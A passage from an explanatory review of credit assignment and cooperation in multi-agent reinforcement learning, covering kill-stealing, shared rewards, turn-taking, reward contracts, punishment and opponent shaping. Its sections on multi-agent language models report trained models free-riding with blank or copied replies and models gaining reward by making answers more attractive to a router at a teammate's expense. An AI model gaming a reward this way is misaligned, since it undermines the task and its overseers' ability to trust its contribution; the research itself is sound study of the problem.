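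*Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains every agent on one collective reward. It points out that in StarCraft, PPO agents trained only on a team reward have matched methods with finer credit assignment, and that agents playing hide-and-seek learned to divide the work.

### Paying only the model whose answer is used

In other systems, several models each propose an answer, and a program called a router chooses one. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses what happens when only the chosen model receives the reward, and its result gives kill stealing an exact mathematical form.

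Suppose the router picks model A's answer 80% of the time and model B's 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1. If both answers are correct, the team earns 1 with or without A, but A still collects 0.8 on average, which B would have received if A had not been there. If only A is correct, A again collects 0.8 on average, but the team would have lost that amount without A. A's reward is the same in both cases, so A cannot use it to determine whether it helped the team.

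Let U_A and U_B be the two models' expected rewards and J = U_A + U_B the team's. A model paid only for its own chosen answers changes its policy in the direction

∇U_A = ∇J − ∇U_B

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to model A's policy raises a quantity fastest. The first term on the right moves A's policy toward a better team result, and the second moves it toward taking reward from B. A can therefore gain by making its answers more attractive to the router, even when B's answers are as good or better.

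Sharing the reward removes the second term but makes each model's reward noisier. Ben-Gal and Tong reduce the noise with a signal much like the difference reward. In their tests on school mathematics problems, teams of nine models learned faster with this more precise signal than with plain sharing, and could train at twice the learning rate. In teams of three, no signal did clearly better than the others, which fits what Radke's team found about team size.

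In this analysis, producing an answer does not reduce a model's own payoff, and the models do not build on each other's answers. The result explains why winner-takes-all rewards encourage stealing, but it does not cover agents' reluctance to make a first move that reduces their own payoff.

### A lazy partner

Laziness has appeared in pairs of language models that take turns. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which one model plans and monitors the solution to a problem and another carries out the steps. Both receive the same reward for the final answer. After training, the second model often copied or summarized the plan, or returned a blank response.

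To measure each model's influence, the researchers hid one of its contributions from the next step and recorded how much the next step's predicted wording changed. Both models had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the second had much less than the first. The pair's score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, and instructions against trivial replies raised it to 75.6%. These are differences of three and six problems, so the change in influence is better evidence of laziness than the scores are.

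The shared reward was one cause of the laziness, and another was ReMA's training rule, which divides each update by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose a two-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation both end in the right answer. Each turn of the short one gets a weight of 1/2, and each turn of the long one gets 1/6, so a blank reply that ends the conversation early can receive three times as much reinforcement as a careful one.

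Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that this rule penalizes short failed conversations more heavily, because the larger weight applies to penalties too, although they argue the opposite. The bias towards short conversations should therefore come mainly from successful ones, where one model has solved the problem with little help. Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't end it, so there must be another cause, possibly the shared reward itself.

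Researchers have tried several remedies. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two models a form of difference reward. This often improved the pair's reasoning, but the gains varied between models and sets of problems. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) supplements the team's reward with an individual reward for each agent. In the simplest version, an agent earns the individual reward by producing output in a valid format. This discourages blank replies, but an agent can still earn the reward with a correctly formatted reply that contributes nothing.

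Little research on credit assignment in language models concerns teams. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) found 56 core methods, only four of them for multiple agents. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free-riding under shared rewards as an open problem. It also questions whether approximations of the Shapley value would remain practical for teams of 100 or more agents.

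### Why the costs matter as much as the reward

The experiments also differ in which agents are penalized for acting. In the air combat study, an aircraft that died received the full penalty of 2, and its teammate received a penalty of 1. But an aircraft received only half the reward for a kill its teammate made. If the two aircraft had instead averaged all their rewards and penalties, the one assisting would have accepted a risk of death of up to 75% for a kill that needed both of them, compared with 56% under the actual rule. It would have accepted no risk for a kill its teammate would get anyway.

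Both figures are the best choices for the pair, whose joint gain from a kill is 1.5 and whose joint loss from a death is 2. This calculation counts only the penalty for a death and leaves out what the dead aircraft might have earned later. Partial sharing therefore left the aircraft too cautious about necessary attacks and still somewhat too eager for unnecessary ones. Full averaging would correct these incentives but make the rewards noisier.

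Penalties for effort had less effect on the other comparisons. The predators lost no reward for moving, so neither had a reason to leave the chase to its partner. The language models searching the maze lost reward for every token, but the whole team shared the loss. In both cases, an agent could help without taking a penalty that its teammates avoided, and sharing the reward improved cooperation.

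In Ševčík's game, an archer lost nothing by firing, but a knight had to approach its target and risk death. Sharing kill rewards left most of that risk with the knight. The survival reward spread the risk, because each surviving teammate lost 2 when a knight died. This may be one reason archers and knights protected each other so well under the survival reward, but it also rewarded agents for every step they lived, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

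In Battle, a healthy enemy takes at least five hits to kill, so attackers need each other more than the aircraft did, which favours sharing the reward. But an army of 64 is far larger than the teams that gained most from sharing, and an agent that attacks alone bears the penalty and the danger. Sharing both rewards and penalties among the few agents close enough to hit the same enemy would suit Battle better than sharing them across the whole army. Ševčík's rule for nearby allies comes closest to this, although it shares only the rewards. Teams trained with it outlasted teams trained on individual kills in all five set-ups, by 27 to 101 steps.

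## Can agents cooperate while the reward stays as it is?

A designer cannot always change who receives the kill reward. The game's rules may set it, as Dota 2's do for last-hit gold, or the agents may have different owners who each train for their own return. Agents can still cooperate if they settle on a convention about who strikes the final blow, reward or punish each other, or account for how their teammates learn. Most of the evidence comes from other *social dilemmas*, games in which choices that benefit each individual leave the group worse off.

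The examples below use a kill reward of 5, a penalty of 0.1 per hit and, unless stated otherwise, a discount factor of 0.95. In the three-hit game, where both agents compete for the kill, the opener's expected return is 2.18 and its teammate's is 2.28. In a harsher version, the *retreat fight*, the opener must withdraw after one hit and its teammate makes the other two. The opener's return is −0.1 and the finisher's is 4.33. If nobody opens, the enemy leaves and both get 0, so an agent facing a single retreat fight never opens.

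### Fixed roles and joint strikes

The simplest convention gives each agent a permanent role. This works in the three-hit game if the agents can agree on who opens, but a larger group has more arrangements to choose from. For example, the three-player volunteer's dilemma in *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models, has three equilibria in which no player randomizes, each with a different volunteer.

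Tessera and colleagues found, in a game without kills, that separately trained agents can learn to divide roles, but less well in larger groups. Fixed roles would still fail in the retreat fight, because a permanent opener would lose 0.1 every time.

Agents can also strike at the same moment, so that nobody goes first. Suppose five agents surround a healthy enemy in Battle, with a discount factor of 0.99. If all five strike, the enemy dies and each agent expects 5/5 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that holds back while the other four strike delays the kill by a turn and expects 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, so joining in is slightly better. But if any of the others holds back, the enemy survives this turn anyway, and the agent's own strike only loses it 0.1. It should therefore strike only if it is at least 92% sure that all four others will, which requires each of them to strike with a probability of about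 98%. A lower discount factor reduces the confidence needed, to 69% at 0.95.

Joint attack is the convention with the most evidence under a final-blow reward, since Ma and colleagues saw their agents besiege opponents in Battle. Their pictures don't show whether the agents timed their first blows together.

### When taking turns holds

Taking turns can make the retreat fight worthwhile for both agents if they expect to meet again. Suppose they alternate roles, and if either refuses to open on its turn, neither ever opens again. An agent that opens loses c now and earns the finisher's return, F, in the next fight. Opening is worthwhile if

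c ≤ δF

where δ is the present value of one unit of reward in the next fight with the same partner. Later fights repeat the same exchange, so they don't change the condition. If the two agents start a new fight every 20 turns, δ is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

| Situation | Present value of the next turn as finisher | Loss from opening | Worth opening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner, with no end in sight | 1.55 | 0.1 | Yes |
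| Same partner, but each fight has an even chance of being the last | 0.78 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Same partner, last fight | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| New partner each time, drawn at random from 63 teammates | 0.04 | 0.1 | No |
| Same partner, but the opener is wounded and at risk | 1.55 | 2 | No |

Cooperation can break down in every fight if the agents know which one is last. If nobody will open in the last fight, the opener in the one before it has nothing to gain either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first fight. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, point out that cooperation in a social dilemma can often be an equilibrium only if the game repeats forever, and that endless repetition also creates infinitely many other equilibria. Turn-taking in the three-hit game can survive a known last fight, because having one agent open is already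 an equilibrium of each fight.

Alternation also depends on recognizing the partner. In Battle, an agent sees its neighbours' positions and health, which does little to help it identify one that previously refused to open. Reputation could replace personal memory. If every teammate refuses to open for an agent known to have shirked, shirking affects that agent's next fight with any teammate, and the value of its next turn as finisher rises from 0.04 back to 1.55.

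*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested something similar in a network of ten agents. One agent used the paper's method, COOPER, and the others would cooperate only with partners whose reputation was above a threshold. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate often enough to meet it, and the others began to cooperate in return. When the COOPER agent was at the hub of the network, gossip spread its reputation to the whole group. The test involved no fighting, so no agent had to decide whether a teammate had shirked or was merely out of reach.

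Agents whose health differs may need to open fights at different rates. The wounded agent in the table would open every third fight, but not every second one. Each time it opened, it would lose 2 and then finish the next two fights, which are together worth about 2.11 to it at the time it opens. Its healthy partner would still gain from opening those two fights. This arrangement is harder to learn than simple alternation, and it has to change whenever an agent's health does.

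### Do learning agents take turns?

Simple Q-learners did worse than chance at taking turns in the closest available test. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) had two to ten agents race for a single prize of 100. At each step, an agent could move towards the prize or stay where it was. An agent that arrived alone got the whole prize. If several but not all arrived together, each got a small fixed reward, and if all arrived together, none got anything. The group's best strategy was to take turns winning.

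The researchers scored the order of winners from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each of n agents wins alone exactly once in every n races. The agents in this table knew who had won the previous race.

| Agents | Q-learning | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

*Alternation scores from the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues.*

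Total rewards did not reveal the agents' poor turn-taking. With five agents, the lowest earner among those that earned anything received 96% as much as the highest. Similarly, agents in a battle can have equal kill counts even if they take turns poorly.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several causes: the benefit of letting another agent win comes only in later races, the other agents keep changing, and agents get no signal of whose turn it is. If the Q-learners' estimates included only rewards up to the end of each race, as is usual when each game is a separate episode, they would leave out the later benefit however high the discount factor. Agents have a better chance of learning to take turns between fights in Battle, where one episode contains many fights.

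Memory also affects whether agents learn to take turns. The researchers trained some agents that saw only positions, and argue that these could in principle have alternated. But every race started from the same positions, so a fixed rule without randomness would produce the same result each time. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, simulated agents followed a rule that took account of their previous choice and its outcome. Pairs choosing between two routes then began to alternate, much as people did in experiments.

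The race rewards only the winner, as a final-blow reward does, but no agent has to weaken a target first. An agent that holds back in the race helps the others by getting out of their way, while one that skips a set-up hit leaves them with more work.

### The smallest payment from the killer

Agents might also pay each other for set-up hits. If the finisher pays x when the enemy dies, T turns after a single set-up hit, the opener breaks even when

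x = c / γᵀ

In the retreat fight, T is 2, so the smallest payment is 0.1/0.9025, or about 0.11. If there are several set-up hits, the payment has to cover all their penalties.

| Fight | Smallest payment for the opener to break even |
|---|---|
| Retreat fight | 0.11 |
| Retreat fight, where danger raises the opener's loss to 1 | 1.11 |
| Battle, with five set-up hits and a discount factor of 0.99 | 0.52 |
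| The same, where danger raises the loss per hit to 0.5 | 2.58 |

In the second Battle example, the opener needs more than half the kill reward. If the loss per hit rose to 1, the opener would need 5.15, which is more than the finisher earns. The two agents would then do better by not attacking the enemy.

A payment can make opening worthwhile without settling which agent opens. In the retreat fight, a payment of 0.11 leaves the opener with nothing overall and the finisher with 4.23, so two agents that could play either role would each wait for the other to open. The roles become equally attractive at a payment of about 2.45. In the three-hit game, where the opener also has a chance at the kill, a payment of 0.105 from a killer that did not open is enough to make the roles equal.

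Willis and colleagues consider a simpler agreement, in which agents commit before the game to hand over a fixed share of all their rewards. In the retreat fight, a share of 2.3% would make an agent willing to open if its teammate won't. They analyze other social dilemmas and look for the smallest transfer that makes cooperation an agent's best choice whatever the others do. In some games this transfer does not grow with the number of players, but in others the agents in a large group have to share almost all their rewards.

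### Gifts and binding contracts

The killer needs an incentive to share its reward, because giving any away after the kill only lowers its return. An opener that foresees this will not count on a share. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, cite a proof that letting agents give each other rewards leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. They propose binding contracts instead. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, any other agent can veto it, and if everyone accepts, the environment carries out the transfers automatically.

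They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector transfer 1.5 in reward to the other player, both get −1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and both accept the contract because it raises each player's return from −2 to −1.

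Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if agents can see the full state and one of them can propose any contract, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group its highest possible total reward. But the proposer can take the entire gain. In the retreat fight, a finisher making the proposal would offer the opener just over 0.11, while an opener making it could ask for almost 4.8. If two or more agents can propose, the result may no longer be best for the group.

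The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including Cleanup, where contracts gave an agent up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste it removed from the river. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best outcome, while agents that could only give gifts reached the same poor outcome as selfish agents. Ordinary training with contracts fell short in Cleanup with four or eight agents, so the researchers had agents spend most of their training under random contracts before learning which to propose. In almost all the complex games, agents trained this way earned at least as much reward as a single controller trained to run the whole group.

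None of the five games rewards kills, although cleaning the river resembles a set-up hit. A contract for kills would need a record of who made the set-up hits, which a designer would also need for an assist bonus. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand, so the agents only had to learn how much reward to transfer and didn't have to work out which actions should earn it.

Agents could also let a mediator choose their actions. *CoopEval* (2026) lets language models propose mediators and vote on them. The mediator acts for every player that delegates to it, and its choice of action can depend on how many do. In a battle, it could order a strike only when the delegating agents were numerous enough to kill the enemy, which would remove the risk of striking alone.

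### Thanking a teammate

Mutual acknowledgement does not need a contract. Phan (2023), in *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method called MATE, in which agents send each other tokens that count as reward. After each turn, an agent calculates whether its prospects have improved:

r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the agent's reward and V is its estimate of future return. If the result is zero or more, the agent sends a token to each neighbour. A neighbour replies with another token if its prospects have improved, counting the token it received, and with a penalty of the same size if they haven't.

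In the retreat fight, this could reward the opener before the kill. Suppose the agents expect no reward from a healthy enemy but have learned to expect one from a wounded enemy. When one agent opens, its teammate's prospects improve by 4.33, and the teammate sends it a token worth 1. This raises the opener's reward for the turn from −0.1 to 0.9. The opener then sends a token back, so the teammate also gains 1. An idle agent nearby would also receive a token, because tokens go to every neighbour, whether or not it helped.

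Sending a token takes nothing from the sender's own reward, so MATE adds to the total reward the agents learn from, even though the game's own rewards stay the same. Phan tested it in Harvest, where 12 agents pick apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. MATE agents cooperated significantly more than agents trained with earlier methods, and kept this advantage even when up to 80% of messages failed. However, agents cooperate in Harvest by holding back from picking apples, whereas setting up another agent's final blow requires them to act.

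Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, calculate that the token must be at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above. If every payoff were ten times larger, the minimum would be 10. A token chosen for a kill reward of 5 might therefore be too small for the four-army battle, where a kill earns up to 100.

An alternative method, DRIVE, bases the transfer between agents on the difference in their rewards. An agent that is doing well reports its latest reward, and its neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward. One agent then transfers the difference to the other. According to the paper, DRIVE agents kept cooperating in several social dilemmas when the rewards changed, while agents using earlier methods did not.

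DRIVE could overcorrect under a final-blow reward. Suppose the finisher earns 4.9 for a kill, while its only neighbour has averaged −0.05 and earns nothing on that turn. If the neighbour makes no report of its own, the formula leaves the finisher with −0.05 and gives the neighbour 4.95. Each agent would then earn more if its teammate landed the final blow, so the agents would wait at the end of the fight instead of at the start.

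### Punishing free-riders

A fine can discourage an agent from waiting. In the three-hit game, an agent gains 0.1 by leaving the opening hit to its teammate, so any fine above 0.1 removes the advantage. But punishing usually reduces the punisher's reward too. If that reduction equals the fine, an opener that has already lost 0.1 must give up at least another 0.1 to punish its teammate. It can recover this loss only if its teammate behaves differently in later fights.

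*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid wasted punishment. Each agent trains a network to predict which of a teammate's actions would most harm its own reward. The agent punishes harmful actions in proportion to the predicted harm, and punishes less often if earlier punishment has not changed the teammate's behaviour.

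One of their games closely resembles the decision to make a set-up hit. Four agents share a map with piles of snow, and clearing a pile adds 6 to every agent's reward but subtracts 4 from the reward of the agent that clears it. An agent therefore gains 2 by clearing a pile itself and 6 if another agent does it. The maximum fine takes 2.1 from both the punished agent and the punisher, so three teammates could together take 6.3 from a free-rider that had avoided losing 4. Agents with adaptive punishment learned to clear all the snow, and did so faster than agents trained with any of the other methods. Under several of those methods, agents left many piles uncleared because they kept waiting for each other.

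Adapting how often agents punished barely changed the group's total reward in the snow game, which was 119.6 with adaptation and 119.5 when agents punished every harmful action they detected. Learning agents soon stopped free-riding, so there was little left to punish. Punishing less often helped mainly against opponents that followed fixed rules and ignored fines. Replacing the trained harm predictor with an untrained one reduced the total to 31.8.

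Punishment also raises the question of who should punish. Everyone benefits when a free-rider reforms, but only the punisher gives up reward to make that happen, so a group can face a second volunteer's dilemma over who imposes the fine. Tang and colleagues avoid this by building punishment into each agent's rule instead of letting the agent decide. Most of the methods that left the decision to the agents failed to produce useful punishment. One method gave two coin-collecting agents extra reward for punishing, so they learned to punish every action, and they stopped learning to collect coins.

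Under a final-blow reward, the method might lead agents to punish the wrong action. Its harm predictor uses the punisher's reward on the same turn. A teammate that refuses to open the attack does not change that reward, but one that lands the killing blow may deprive the punisher of a reward of 5. The predictor would therefore tend to classify kills as harmful and miss refusals to open. This problem does not arise in the snow game because clearing a pile immediately rewards every agent.

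### Anticipating what a teammate will learn

An agent can influence its teammates through what its behaviour teaches them. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its teammate's policy were fixed. LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, assumes that the teammate is about to learn as well. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns, the first agent tries to increase

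V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

The added term is the teammate's next learning step, and η is its size. Because that step depends on θ₁, the agent can choose a policy that steers it.

In a volunteer's dilemma, LOLA can encourage an agent to hold back. Suppose volunteering costs 0.5, everyone gains 1 if anybody volunteers, and two players each volunteer half the time. Volunteering and free-riding then both return 0.5, so an ordinary learner has no reason to change. But if one player volunteers only 40% of the time, free-riding returns only 0.4 to the other, which learns to volunteer more. A LOLA player anticipates this and volunteers less. Paired with an ordinary learner, it can end up with a teammate that always volunteers, so at least the enemy is killed. If both players use LOLA and start with the same policy, both volunteer less, and it becomes more likely that nobody does.

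Tang's team gave LOLA agents the option to punish and compared LOLA with their own method. LOLA agents learned to clear snow, but more slowly than agents trained with the team's method. In the coin game, where taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent, LOLA agents learned to take such coins less often but did not stop. They failed to cooperate in a hunting game where catching a stag required at least two agents.

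*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes three weaknesses of LOLA: it requires the other agent's learning rule, its calculations are noisy, and it accounts for only the immediate effect on the other agent's learning. A later method, M-FOS, treats a series of games as one longer game in which the other players update their policies between games. It can therefore learn from experience how its behaviour affects them over many games, without being given their learning rule.

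In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents infer what kind of partner they face as they play. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) searches for new learning rules instead of designing them by hand. These methods come from work on repeated social dilemmas, not battles with a kill reward. A longer view could help in such battles, because an agent could learn that taking its turn as opener keeps its teammate willing to do the same. But it could also learn that refusing to open trains the teammate to do all the opening.
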